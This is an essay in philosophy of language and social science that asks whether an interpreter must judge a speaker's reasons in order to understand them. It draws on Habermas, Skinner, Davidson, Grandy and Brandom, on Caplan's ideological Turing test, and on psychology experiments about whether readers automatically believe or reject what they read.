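Habermas would say that the chemist understands Priestley's theory so well because she can relate it to her own. In 1985 he gave the example of Aristotle's physics, arguing that until we see clearly how Aristotle's basic concepts relate to Newton's, we do not know exactly in what sense Aristotle wanted to "explain" natural events. The chemist has no such difficulty with Priestley, because she can see that he thought burning adds something to the air, while she thinks it removes something.

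This comparison is useful to her, but it cannot be part of understanding the theory. Priestley's first readers could not have made the comparison, because nobody had yet worked out the modern theory, but they still understood him. They had their own standards for judging him, and many of them accepted the reasoning she rejects. But they and she can follow the same inference equally well, and their opposite verdicts don't help explain how they do so.

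Some scientific judgements are harder for an outsider to work through. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that scientists rely on a trained sense of plausibility that they cannot fully put into words. One of his examples was Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed in 1950 that Venus had swept past the earth as a comet and caused disasters described in the Bible. Astronomers dismissed the book, some without reading it, and Polanyi defended them. He thought that science depends on such judgements even though nobody can prove them correct when they are made.

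Suppose a historian with no training in astronomy reads the astronomers' letters, which call the book absurd and give few further reasons. She has no argument to work through, and reading the letters as a virtual participant won't give her the training on which the astronomers' judgement depended. She may still understand them. She knows from her own work how one can suspect that a document is forged before being able to say what is wrong with it, and she can see why the astronomers trusted a similar feeling. She has then reconstructed their reason without being able to judge it.

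Habermas could reply that the astronomers could have expanded their reaction into an argument about orbits if pressed. Perhaps they could have, but a thesis that Habermas quotes in his 1985 essay makes it doubtful that people always can. The German philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach held that there will always be a gap between the rationality we claim for ourselves and what we can spell out as rational. If he is right, part of the standard by which people judge remains unstated, however long they explain themselves. Habermas allows the *interpreter* to apply her standards intuitively, but this doesn't help when the speaker's intuitions come from training that she lacks.

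### A historian and a witch-trial judge

The historian Quentin Skinner's conclusion looks like the opposite of Habermas's. In *Truth and Explanation in History* (2010), he argues that historians who want to explain past beliefs should ask whether people at the time had sufficient grounds for holding them to be true, and shouldn't ask at all whether they were true.

Skinner's main example is Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's well-known history of the peasants of Languedoc, in southern France. Ladurie regarded the peasants' belief in witches as "mass delirium" and looked for its cause. He suggested that the Reformation had left them without the spiritual help of their priests, and that they were frustrated by the failure of social revolt. Skinner objects that Ladurie took the falsity of the belief as proof that it was irrational. The peasants may also have believed, as nearly everyone in sixteenth-century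 Europe did, that the Bible is the word of God. The Bible mentions witches and orders that they be put to death, so for people who believed it was God's word, doubting that witches existed would have meant doubting God.

The problem is clearer in the case of a judge, because he has to weigh evidence. A judge might record that a woman floated when her neighbours threw her into a pond, and treat this as a sign that she was guilty of witchcraft. A modern reader can identify his reason but can't see why anybody would think it was one. King James VI of Scotland wrote in 1597 that water refuses to receive witches because they have thrown off the water of their baptism. A historian who knows this can see why floating counted against the woman. If the judge had convicted another woman after she sank, the historian could also say that he had broken his own rule, without endorsing the rule herself.

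Skinner thinks that before historians call someone "irrational", they should find out what norms people had for forming and justifying beliefs, and then ask whether that person followed them. Historians need not apply their own standards. This directly conflicts with Habermas's claim that an interpreter can take a position only by standards she has accepted as correct.

Skinner and Habermas are closer on other points. Skinner gives up asking whether the belief was *true*, but Habermas's argument is about whether the *reasons* for it were good, and Skinner does want historians to ask about reasons. He also brings in more of his own standards than he admits. He says that believers in witchcraft count as rational only if they cared about whether their beliefs cohered and, where appropriate, about evidence. It would be surprising if every society had such a norm, and Skinner would presumably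 apply the requirement even to one that didn't. He rejects the historian Stuart Clark's view that a belief system is rational once we have shown that it was acceptable from the inside. He also grants that we could not enter our ancestors' world unless we shared many of their beliefs and some of their ideas about how to construct an argument.

Habermas sometimes describes understanding in a way that Skinner could accept. In the 1985 essay, he writes that we understand mythical thinking only when we can say why people had good reasons for their confidence in it. This is nearly what Skinner wants to know about witchcraft, and a historian can find it out without judging the reasons good by her own standards. But Habermas also asks her to relate their kind of explanation to the kind she accepts and to show what people have learnt in between. Doing so for witchcraft would mean writing a history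 of how Europeans stopped believing in witches. Such a history is worth writing, but one can understand the judge without it.

Skinner's example also shows how judging can get in the way of understanding. Ladurie applied his own standards, found the belief absurd and looked for causes instead of reasons. Habermas would agree that Ladurie had failed to understand the peasants, and would tell him to take their reasons more seriously. But the case is still awkward for the view that judging makes understanding possible, because Ladurie's verdict on the belief was correct.

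### Leaving the question open

As Habermas reports it, McCarthy objected that an interpreter needn't say yes or no. The interpreter can also abstain, leaving open whether other people's standards of rationality, and therefore their reasons, are valid. Skinner's advice that historians set aside the question of truth is very similar.

Habermas answers that abstaining is itself a position, because a person who abstains has reasons for doing so. He also answers that someone who abstains is only putting the problem off and has stopped trying to interpret. A reader who shakes her head at a myth and moves on, or who remarks that Aristotle and Newton simply had different paradigms, is more or less admitting that she hasn't understood.

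These answers don't fit together well. According to the first, a person can understand while abstaining, but according to the second, abstaining is a sign that she doesn't yet understand, so full understanding would require a yes or a no after all.

His earlier and more moderate view, that one can understand a reason by seeing why nobody can settle it yet, works well for a reader who cannot tell whether an argument succeeds. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. Anselm argued that if God existed only in people's minds, one could think of something greater, a God who also existed in reality, and that God must therefore exist in reality. Many readers feel sure that this argument goes wrong but cannot say how. One such reader might suspect the step that treats existence as making a thing greater, know the arguments for and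 against it, and remain undecided. She has weighed the argument and taken a position on it by abstaining. It would be unreasonable to say she has given up on interpreting it, when philosophers have studied it for over nine hundred years and still disagree.

A historian who sets aside the question of whether witches exist differs from Anselm's reader, who answers the argument by saying that she can't decide. The historian knows that the accused woman was innocent, and she leaves the question out because the answer wouldn't help her explain what the judge did. Her abstention is therefore "rationally motivated", in Habermas's phrase, but her reason concerns her own research. It has no bearing on the strength of the judge's evidence, so she hasn't given the judge an answer.

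Habermas therefore has to decide which kinds of abstention count as taking a position. If only the first kind counts, his thesis accommodates Anselm's reader and keeps real content, but the historian is a counterexample to it, because she understands the judge without answering him. If her abstention counts too, almost any careful reader will have taken a position, and the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that understanding takes some thought.

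Rochberg-Halton raises a different difficulty about myths: they may not contain reasons at all. He quotes D. H. Lawrence's view that a myth is never an argument and that one can draw no conclusion from it. Lawrence says that a myth expresses an experience too deep for explanation, and gives the example of Chronos. If Lawrence is right, a listener who asked whether people had good grounds for the story would have misunderstood it. Habermas assumes that myths are meant to explain things but, as Rochberg-Halton points out, never examines one. Some myths surely were meant as explanations, for instance of why there are seasons, but the argument about reasons doesn't apply to the others.

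### What the interpreter has to judge

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound only if the premises are also true. The interpreter has to judge something like validity. The chemist sees that Priestley's conclusion follows if phlogiston exists, and the historian sees that floating is a sign of guilt if water rejects witches. Both have to draw the inference themselves, which Carroll's Tortoise refused to do. They don't have to decide whether the assumption is true, although both have a firm opinion about it.

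One might object that this makes everyday reasons look too much like proofs. The student who won't fetch the water because the tap is too far away isn't deducing anything. He thinks that missing the end of the seminar matters more than the professor's thirst, and the sociologist at the back seems to need some feeling for how much each of these matters in order to follow him. But she can estimate how much they matter to someone who came to hear the discussion. People do this when they choose a present for a friend whose taste they don't share. They don't have to like the present, though they do have to use their own sense of what goes with what, and they may get it wrong.

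The argument shows that an interpreter must do two of the four things that "assessing" can mean, which are to identify and to reconstruct the reasons a speaker gives. To reconstruct them, she has to reason along with the speaker rather than only record them as an observer would. The argument doesn't show that she must judge by her own standards whether the reasons support the claim, and Habermas never said that she must accept the claim.

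The teacher still cannot reconstruct the reasoning in the student's failed proof without judging it, and such cases are probably not rare. When two people share their standards and most of their beliefs, a reason that fails by the speaker's standards and beliefs also fails by the hearer's, and a hearer who follows it closely will usually see that it fails. This makes Habermas's thesis very plausible for conversations between colleagues or neighbours. It is least plausible for historians and anthropologists, who often study people whose beliefs they reject, yet he proposed it for the social sciences.

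## Two other accounts of interpretation: Davidson's charity and Brandom's scorekeeping

The American philosopher Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language. He concluded that she cannot begin unless she takes the speaker to be right about most things. This argument is about the speaker's beliefs taken together, so it does not fill the gap in Habermas's argument, which failed to show why an interpreter must judge the reasons behind each utterance.

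### Interpreting a language from scratch

Suppose a linguist goes to live among people whose language no outsider has studied, with no dictionary or translator. Davidson calls her task radical interpretation and allows her very little evidence. According to *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*, she can use the events around the speakers and the occasions on which they speak. Davidson also assumes she can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means.

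She hears a woman say "toru mele" as rain begins to fall. Other people agree with the words in other showers and reject them in sunshine. So she guesses that "toru mele" is true, whenever somebody says it, if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time. She makes similar guesses about other sentences, then looks for recurring parts so that her theory can also cover sentences she has not heard. If people also use "toru" at the river and over the cooking pot, perhaps it means water and "mele" means falling. She can test this by listening for "mele" when a coconut falls. The finished theory would give the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true, and Frege thought that a person who understands a sentence knows these conditions.

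The linguist's first guess already assumes that the woman is mostly right about the weather. The woman says "toru mele" in the rain because of what the words mean and what she believes about the weather, and the linguist can observe neither. If, whenever it rained, the woman believed that the sun was shining, the words might mean that the sun is shining. No record of what she says in which weather could rule this out. The linguist rules it out by assuming that the woman is mostly right, and to apply this assumption she has to rely on her own view of whether it is raining.

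Davidson calls the assumption the principle of charity. Lander University's entry on the principle distinguishes coherence, which requires the speaker's thoughts to be logically consistent, from correspondence, which requires her to respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in similar circumstances. An interpreter needs the assumption to get from what people say to what they mean, so making it is not a matter of kindness, despite the name.

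Davidson thought that people also rely on charity when they interpret speakers of their own language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a stranger in line at the supermarket. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson imagines someone watching a ketch sail past while her friend admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. If the friend has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and has made no mistake about the boat. To work this out, she has to decide for herself which kind of boat it is.

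### Agreement on most things

Charity requires agreement on *most* things because the content of a belief depends on other beliefs. Suppose the woman tells the linguist that rain is the weeping of an ancestor. To count this as a false belief about rain, the linguist must suppose that the woman also believes that rain falls from the sky, wets people and fills the river. If the woman believed none of these things, nothing would make her belief one about rain. So the linguist can find her mistaken only where they already agree about a great deal.

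Davidson asks more of an interpreter than Habermas does in one respect. Habermas allows her to reject what a speaker says or to abstain, whereas Davidson requires her to accept most of what the speaker believes. Of the four acts, then, Davidson requires accepting as well as judging. But most of the beliefs she has to accept are too dull for anyone to state. The historian and the witch-trial judge can disagree about witches only because they agree on such things as that ponds are wet and that people can drown in them.

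Davidson requires much less for any single utterance. The linguist can reject what the woman says about the ancestor, or have no opinion about it, and still understand her. Similarly, someone doing a crossword can leave any one clue unsolved, but if she leaves most of them, she will have no crossing letters to help with the rest.

Charity doesn't settle which utterances to count as false. Rawling points out that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, will respect the principle and fit everything a speaker does. If the friend on the shore had left his glasses at home, one listener might decide that he had misjudged the boat and another that he used the word oddly, and each could adjust the rest of her interpretation to match. Habermas's thesis therefore doesn't follow from Davidson's. Charity explains why a person with no views about the world could not interpret anybody, but an interpreter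 who has such views can still withhold judgement on the particular claim she is interpreting.

People who agree can both be wrong. Two medieval astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth still understood each other. Davidson also argued that nobody could be wrong about most things, but those arguments matter more to the theory of knowledge than to the dispute about interpreters. Even if those arguments fail, each astronomer still had to judge the other's beliefs by what he himself took to be true.

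### Errors that make sense

The philosopher Richard Grandy thought that charity gives interpreters the wrong aim. In *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), he imagines a man named Paul who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted to make as much of Paul's speech true as possible would think he meant the man in the garden, but any sensible guest would think he had made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him.

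Grandy therefore proposed a principle of humanity, under which an interpreter supposes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world much as her own are. In Daniel Dennett's wording, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, she attributes to him the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". The speaker can be wrong any number of times, provided that his errors are intelligible. Davidson's requirement of correspondence gives the same result for Paul, if it means that the interpreter should consider what she would have noticed from where he stood. The principles differ more clearly over witchcraft, where the interpreter can see how she might have shared an error but gains nothing by trying to interpret it as a true belief.

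The principle of humanity requires an interpreter to reconstruct a speaker's reasons. She does this by asking what she would have concluded in the speaker's place, but she doesn't have to decide whether the reasons are good. This is close to what Skinner wanted from historians.

The weak point is the phrase "in those circumstances". If a modern chemist imagines herself in Priestley's laboratory with everything she now knows, she will not believe in phlogiston, and his belief will look mad. If she gives up everything that he didn't know or believe, she will agree with him, because she has imagined being Priestley. The principle is useful only between these extremes, so she has to decide how much of her own outlook to keep. She could reasonably give up her chemistry but keep her sense of what follows from what.

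### Brandom's scoreboard

The American philosopher Robert Brandom is closer to Habermas than Davidson or Grandy is, because he too explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, he says that a person who asserts something permits others to rely on it in their own reasoning and takes on a responsibility to defend it if somebody challenges her. In his terms, she *undertakes a commitment*, and whether she is *entitled* to it depends on whether she can back it up.

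Like a scorekeeper in baseball, each of her hearers keeps a running record of what every speaker, including himself, is committed and entitled to. Each new assertion changes this score, and understanding the assertion means knowing how it does so. A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things does not understand the words, because it does not know what follows from something being red or what would count against it.

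Suppose Anna has gathered some pale young mushrooms in a wood near her new home. "These are safe to eat," she tells her neighbour Ben. When he asks how she knows, she says that they are straw mushrooms, which she used to pick as a child in another country. Ben thinks they are death caps, which look much the same when young and can kill. His record now reads as follows:

| Claim | Is Anna committed to it? | Is she entitled to it? | Is Ben committed to it? |
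|---|---|---|---|
| These are straw mushrooms | Yes, she has said so | No, her childhood experience doesn't cover local death caps | No |
| These are safe to eat | Yes, she has said so | No, because it depends on their being straw mushrooms | No |
| These will not harm her children | Yes, it follows from what she has said | No, for the same reason | No |
| These are death caps | No | She doesn't claim it | Yes |

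Anna has never mentioned her children, but Ben counts her as committed to the third claim. Brandom thinks people are committed to whatever follows from what they acknowledge, whether or not they have noticed it. Anna keeps a record too, and in hers she is entitled to everything she has said and Ben is being too particular. If he points to a ring on the stem, which straw mushrooms don't have, he challenges her entitlement, and she must either answer him or take back her claim.

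The columns correspond quite closely to the acts of assessing. To fill in Anna's commitments, Ben identifies her reason and reconstructs how she gets from it to her conclusion. When he decides whether she is entitled to the conclusion, he judges the reason. If he added the conclusion to his own commitments, he would be accepting it. Brandom uses the same three attitudes to explain what it is to credit someone with knowledge. Ben would say that Anna *knew* the mushrooms were safe only if he thought she was committed and entitled to that claim, and endorsed it himself.

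Brandom defines understanding a speech act as "being able to attribute the right commitments in response". A visitor who knew nothing about mushrooms could do this for Anna. He would see that she had vouched for the children's dinner, and he could leave open whether she was entitled to. But Brandom also says that a competent speaker can tell good reasons from bad, so a visitor who could never do so would not count as keeping score. On his account, understanding requires the ability to judge reasons, but a hearer doesn't have to use it on every claim he understands.

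### What Anna believes "that" and what she believes "of"

Ben can report Anna's belief in two ways. He can say, "Anna believes *that* these mushrooms are safe", which puts it in terms she would accept. Or he can say, "Anna believes *of* some death caps that they are safe." She would object, since she doesn't think any death cap is safe, but the report is correct if Ben is right about the mushrooms. He attributes to Anna the belief that they are safe and takes responsibility himself for calling them death caps.

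Suppose A records B as claiming that F(*t*), where *t* picks out a thing and F describes it. Suppose A also accepts that *t* is the same thing as *t′*. By Brandom's general rule, A may then report that B claims of *t′* that F(it), even if B has never heard of *t′* or would deny that the two are the same. People often blur this kind of report with a report in B's own terms, sometimes on purpose. In one of Brandom's examples, a sly prosecutor says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney trusts the man who has just testified, but only the prosecutor thinks he is a liar.

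Both kinds of report are useful. If Ben wants to predict what Anna will do, he should think of her as believing that the mushrooms are safe, because this explains why she is heating the oil. A doctor treating her family needs to know what they actually ate. Brandom makes the same point with a hunter who shoots a cow she takes for a deer. We use her description of the animal, "deer", to explain what she was trying to do, and our own, "cow", to explain what she succeeded in doing.

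Reports with "of" also help people with very different beliefs learn from one another. Scharp, in *Communication and content*, describes the problem that two people with different beliefs may never mean the same thing if the content of a claim depends on everything else the speaker believes. Brandom answers that they can still talk about the same thing. If a shaman says that a liquor distilled from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria, a visitor may not know what to make of this. Once she learns that the liquor contains quinine, she can report that he believes *of quinine* that it prevents malaria, and can compare his claim with what she knows about the drug.

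Her use of her own knowledge to report the shaman's claim seems to support Habermas, but she has judged only what the liquor is. She has not decided whether it prevents malaria, or whether the shaman has good reasons for thinking so. The "of" report lets her judge his claim, which she may do later or not at all.

Historians who follow Skinner mostly write reports of the form "he believed that ...". In a passage quoted by Cristina Lafont, Brandom says that such an interpretation shows how an author "understood what she was claiming", including what she would have counted as evidence. Lafont adds that an interpreter has to go further to assess whether the claim was true. A historian can write that the judge believed that the floating woman was a witch without giving her own opinion, but if she writes that he believed *of an innocent woman* that she was a witch, she is herself saying that the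 woman was innocent. Readers usually want to know both what the judge believed and whether it was true, but only the first kind of report is needed to explain the verdict.

### Habermas and Brandom in 2000

In 2000 the *European Journal of Philosophy* published an essay by Habermas on Brandom's book *Making It Explicit* (1994), along with a reply by Brandom. Habermas (2000) calls the book a milestone, but he complains that it "identifies the interpreter with a public that assesses the utterance of a speaker" and leaves out the person the speaker is addressing, from whom she expects an answer. Ben could have filled in his entire record just by overhearing Anna. Habermas thinks that when Anna tells Ben the mushrooms are safe, she is asking him for a yes or a no, and that his answer will create obligations for both of them.

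Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, largely accepts the description. He notes that a scorekeeper can also challenge a speaker, which is more than observing her, but he agrees that his book makes little of face-to-face conversation. He denies that this is a fault, because people can carry out a joint project without the full mutual understanding Habermas has in mind. He compares them to ballroom dancers, who share a dance although one steps forward as the other steps back. He also rejects Habermas's view that the point of language is to reach mutual understanding, because he doesn't think language has a point. Language lets people form goals they could not otherwise have had, so it cannot be a tool for reaching a goal they already had.

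Brandom grants that speakers usually want an answer, as Anna does. But he wants to explain what an assertion is without relying on intentions and expectations, since he thinks only creatures who make assertions can have them. He therefore allows that there could be people who make claims and draw inferences but never seek a reply.

Brandom seems to be right about understanding. Ben has to know what Anna has claimed before he can reject it, and he would know it equally well behind the hedge. Habermas should also be careful with this objection, because his own virtual participant, the scholar reading documents by people long dead, never answers anybody either. If understanding a speaker required being someone the speaker expects to reply, she would not understand her documents. Habermas would do better to argue that nobody could *learn* to keep score without having talked to people who expected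 answers. That is plausible, and Brandom has little reason to deny it, given his emphasis on challenges.

Commentators disagree about how far apart Brandom and Habermas are. Barbara Fultner argues in *Inferentialism and communicative action* (2002) that Brandom's speakers are thoroughly involved with one another, since they inherit each other's commitments and must justify their claims when challenged. Hendley defends a qualified version of Habermas's objection in *From the Second to the Third Person and Back Again* (2005). In *Criticism and normativity* (2009), Testa describes Brandom's interpreter as attributing a commitment and then accepting or rejecting it, which would make Brandom almost a Habermasian. This description fits a scorekeeper who tracks both speakers' commitments and their entitlement to them, but it doesn't show that someone who leaves entitlement unassessed has failed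 to understand.

### A lawyer, an actor and an ideological Turing test

A defence lawyer whose client says he spent the night at his sister's may work out what the story commits him to without ever asking herself whether it is true. His sister must have been at home, his phone should not have been across town, and he can't also say that he was too drunk to remember where he was. The lawyer is carefully keeping Brandom's record of her client's commitments, but she records none of her own.

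She will judge her client's reasons as well, because the prosecutor will exploit any weakness she misses. But she needs to know what the jury will make of them, which may differ from her own view. If she thinks jurors trust confident witnesses too much, she may call one whose evidence she considers worthless. She judges the reason by both the jurors' standards and her own, but only the first judgment affects what she does in court.

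A convincing performance doesn't show that an actor understands his character's reasons. Someone playing Creon, the king in Sophocles' *Antigone* who forbids the burial of a rebel, may think him a monster and still apply Grandy's principle by working out why a ruler just out of a civil war would consider the ban necessary. But he might give the same performance by copying another actor's voice and gestures, just as he might play a physicist convincingly without understanding a line about angular momentum. Improvising would be a better test. If another actor asked Creon whether he would leave his own son unburied, the actor playing him would have to answer without a script, in a way that fit what Creon had already said.

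In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, proposed a test of this kind on Econlib. He was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan called the test an "ideological Turing test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

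To pass, a person must know which reasons his opponents give and anticipate which ones they will find convincing, as the lawyer does with the jury. He can pass even if he thinks the reasons are bad or has no view of them. Caplan's interest in the test depends on that possibility. He argues that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if explaining it correctly nearly always leads to agreement. Neither result would be evidence if nobody could explain a position without agreeing with it.

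Failing the test proves less than passing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reports a libertarian's attempt to argue like a liberal, which more readers judged unsuccessful than successful. He pointed out that they already knew he was a libertarian. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric, a matter of style that has little to do with whether he understood liberal reasons. A former socialist who read Caplan's post expected to state the arguments for socialism easily but doubted that he could still *sell* them, because he no longer believed them. If he was right, accepting a view may help someone sound like its supporters even when it doesn't help him understand their reasons.

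In another comment on Econlib, the economist David Friedman recalled a conversation at Harvard in 1964, when he was a student supporting Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican candidate for president. A friendly stranger asked how he could support Goldwater. On one issue after another, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and could not immediately answer. Finally, the stranger tentatively asked whether he was defending these positions as a joke. The stranger thought he was being charitable, because he considered Friedman too intelligent to believe something so obviously wrong. He would have done better to ask Grandy's question of what an intelligent person might have read or cared about that would lead him to support Goldwater.

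## Experiments on whether readers judge what they read

The stranger who questioned David Friedman about Goldwater followed one unfamiliar argument after another. He may have judged each argument as he heard it, or only when he tried to answer. Psychologists have tried to find out when people normally make such judgments, mostly by timing people's responses to short sentences.

Experiments can show whether people judge what they read as they understand it, but not that understanding requires judging. Habermas claims that nobody can understand a reason without taking a position on it. One clear case of a reader who did so would refute him, but even if every reader tested judged what they read, that would leave open whether they had to. Clear cases are hard to find because the usual sign of judging is a delay of a few hundredths of a second, and an experiment that finds no delay may have been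 too insensitive to detect it.

### Believing first and rejecting afterwards

Descartes thought that a person can hold an idea in mind and decide afterwards whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the two views to two libraries. In Descartes's library, the librarian tags fiction red and non-fiction blue, so a book without a tag is one she hasn't read. In Spinoza's, she tags only fiction, so a new novel looks like non-fiction until she reads it. The two systems differ only while some books are unread, so Gilbert and his colleagues studied what happens when people are interrupted while assessing an idea.

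In one experiment, 35 students were told that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", with invented words in place of Hopi ones, and usually followed each sentence with the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this label appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Afterwards, the students said which sentences had been true and which false.

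| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption affected only the false sentences, as Spinoza's view implies. The students don't seem to have been guessing "true" when they forgot a sentence, because they answered "false" (8%) more often than "true" (3%) for sentences they had never seen. But each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the percentages for those sentences, on which the result depends, come from about seventy answers.

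In another experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. Interrupting them reduced their success at identifying false smiles from 65% to 35% but had little effect on their success with true ones. Telling them beforehand that a smile was false didn't help. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. If they had speed-read a false sentence about glarks, they were more likely to call it true when they saw it again a few seconds later.

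Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then studied whether such mistakes affect people's other judgments, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red, and some had to search for digits while reading the false ones. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, reports that these distracted readers, unlike those who could concentrate, recommended harsher sentences when the false statements made the crime look worse than when they made it look milder. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) concludes from such findings that we generally believe what people tell us, even when we know it is false. *Belief*, a later defence of this view, adds that people use what they accepted while distracted as premises in reasoning, like any other belief.

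Even if Gilbert and Mandelbaum are right, their view does not support Habermas's. Readers would accept everything they understood, but they would do so before weighing anything, so their acceptance would not be a response to the speaker's reasons. Of the four acts of assessing, they would be accepting without judging. The students in the Hopi experiment also could not judge the statements they read, since they had no way of telling whether a twyrin was a doctor. The experiment tested how well they remembered whether the experimenter had called each statement true or false.

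### Whether readers can suspend belief

Peters points out that the interruptions may have produced the beliefs they were supposed to reveal. A student could have been neutral about the twyrin until the tone sounded, then accepted the sentence because she could no longer think about it. Something similar may have happened with the glarks, since the experimenters had told the students to read quickly.

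In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov tested whether people can stay neutral about a statement they understand. They showed participants a face with a statement about the person, such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", and said that the statement was true, that it was false, or nothing about its truth. Then a word appeared for a quarter of a second, and participants had to say whether it was an English word. According to Peters, they recognised "optimist" faster after a statement they had been told was true than after one they had been told was false or knew nothing about. If people automatically believed whatever they understood, they should have been as fast after a statement of unknown truth as after a true one. One could reply that they believed the statement of unknown truth less firmly, but that would make Mandelbaum's claim much less striking.

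Participants in the experiment with the smiling men had to answer "true" or "false" and could not say they were unsure. Chris Street and Alan Kingstone (2016) showed people clips of speakers who were lying or telling the truth, labelled each clip as a lie or the truth, and distracted some viewers with a tone. According to Peters, viewers tended to take speakers for honest when they had to choose between truth and lie, but showed no such tendency when they could also answer "unsure".

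Later researchers have tried to separate what people remember from what they guess. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, told 208 people to imagine that a consumer institute had checked some advertising claims, such as that a jam contained no additives. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and unchecked claims had no badge. If people stored only a "false" tag, they should have remembered the red badges better than the green ones and confused the green-badged claims with the unchecked ones. After a correction for guessing, people who had seen mostly true claims remembered the green badge for 62% of the claims they recognised and the red badge for 66%. For people who had seen mostly false claims, the figures were 61% and 57%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Participants remembered much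 less often that a claim had been unchecked (26% and 36% respectively). Nobody interrupted them, so the experiment tested how people store truth and falsity when they can pay attention, which is not quite what Gilbert had tested.

Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, as Gilbert had found, but more often mistook true ones for false when they were implausible. So when people lose track of what the experimenter told them, they seem to rely on what they already think likely. Students in the Hopi experiment had no prior opinion about twyrins, so their results are a poor guide to how people read about things they know.

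### The epistemic Stroop task

Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) had already used statements that readers could check against their own knowledge, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible". Peters reports that distracting readers while they learned these statements did not lead them to accept the false ones. But readers might have believed at first that soft soap was edible and consulted their knowledge only during the test. The researchers therefore added new statements to the test and sometimes gave people less time to answer. Hurrying people made their answers to the new statements worse but had only a moderate effect on their answers to statements they had already read. Readers had apparently checked those statements while reading them, despite the distraction.

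The same researchers introduced the epistemic Stroop task. In the ordinary Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slow to say "green" when the word "red" is printed in green, because they can't help reading it. In the epistemic version, participants read a short sentence one word at a time and say whether the last word is spelled correctly. After "Soft soap is edible", the right answer is yes, because "edible" is spelled correctly. But people took longer to give that answer, and made more mistakes, than after a true sentence. They had noticed that the sentence was false, and this seems to have inclined them to say no, although nobody had asked them whether it was true.

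Peters argues that these readers rejected the false sentences automatically. Gilbert holds that rejecting a statement takes effort, but the readers had no reason to put effort into checking a statement about soap while they were looking for spelling mistakes. This seems right, although the task can't rule out that they believed the sentences for an instant first.

The delays are small. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, mention delays of 31 and 24 milliseconds in earlier versions where people judged the colour of the last word. In their own version, 84 German adults read claims about matters such as biofuels, cannabis and vegan diets for children, and said whether the last word was blue. They took 523 milliseconds on average to answer "yes" after a false claim and 473 after a true one. False claims also slowed their "no" answers, which an inclination to say no would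 not explain, so false claims may simply be more distracting. But when Abendroth and Richter repeated the experiment with 226 people, false claims slowed "yes" answers by about 45 milliseconds and did not slow "no" answers, which makes distraction a less likely explanation.

### What the reader is trying to do

These findings show that people often check whether a sentence is true without being asked to, but it is less clear whether they always do. Daniel Wiswede and colleagues had people read a simple sentence and then press a key for the word "true" or "false". Between these trials, one group judged whether other sentences were true, while another only compared sentences with each other. The truth of the sentence affected both response speed and brain recordings in the first group, but neither in the second. Yet the recordings in both groups showed a response to words that didn't fit together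 in meaning, so the people who compared sentences were evidently following what they read. Wiswede and his colleagues concluded that readers check for truth only when their task has put them in a frame of mind to do so.

If so, this is close to a counterexample to Habermas's view. But other experiments have found the effect in readers whose task did not call for evaluation. In *Non-strategic detection of identity-threatening information* (2022), Abendroth, Nauroth and colleagues asked 77 psychology students to press a key for "true" or "false", and occasionally to say whether a sentence had described an action, which they could do without considering whether the sentence was true. The students were still slower to press the key for "true" after a false sentence such as "Psychologists do not like coffee."

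It is difficult to design a task that gives readers no hint that truth matters. The words "true" and "false" on the screen may have been a hint to the psychology students. Judging colours avoids this problem, but Abendroth and Richter's participants had given their opinions on biofuels and other topics just before they started. So readers probably check familiar facts routinely, but nobody has shown that they can't stop.

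### Opinions and moral values

Habermas was interested in claims that people dispute, unlike claims about soap. Gilead, Sela and Maril, in *That's My Truth* (2018), asked people to judge quickly whether statements of opinion were grammatical. In an example given by Abendroth and Richter, some participants read "The Internet has made people more isolated" and others read "The Internet has made people more sociable". People were faster to confirm that a statement was grammatical if they agreed with it. They stated their opinions only afterwards, so the experimenters hadn't reminded them of their views before the task.

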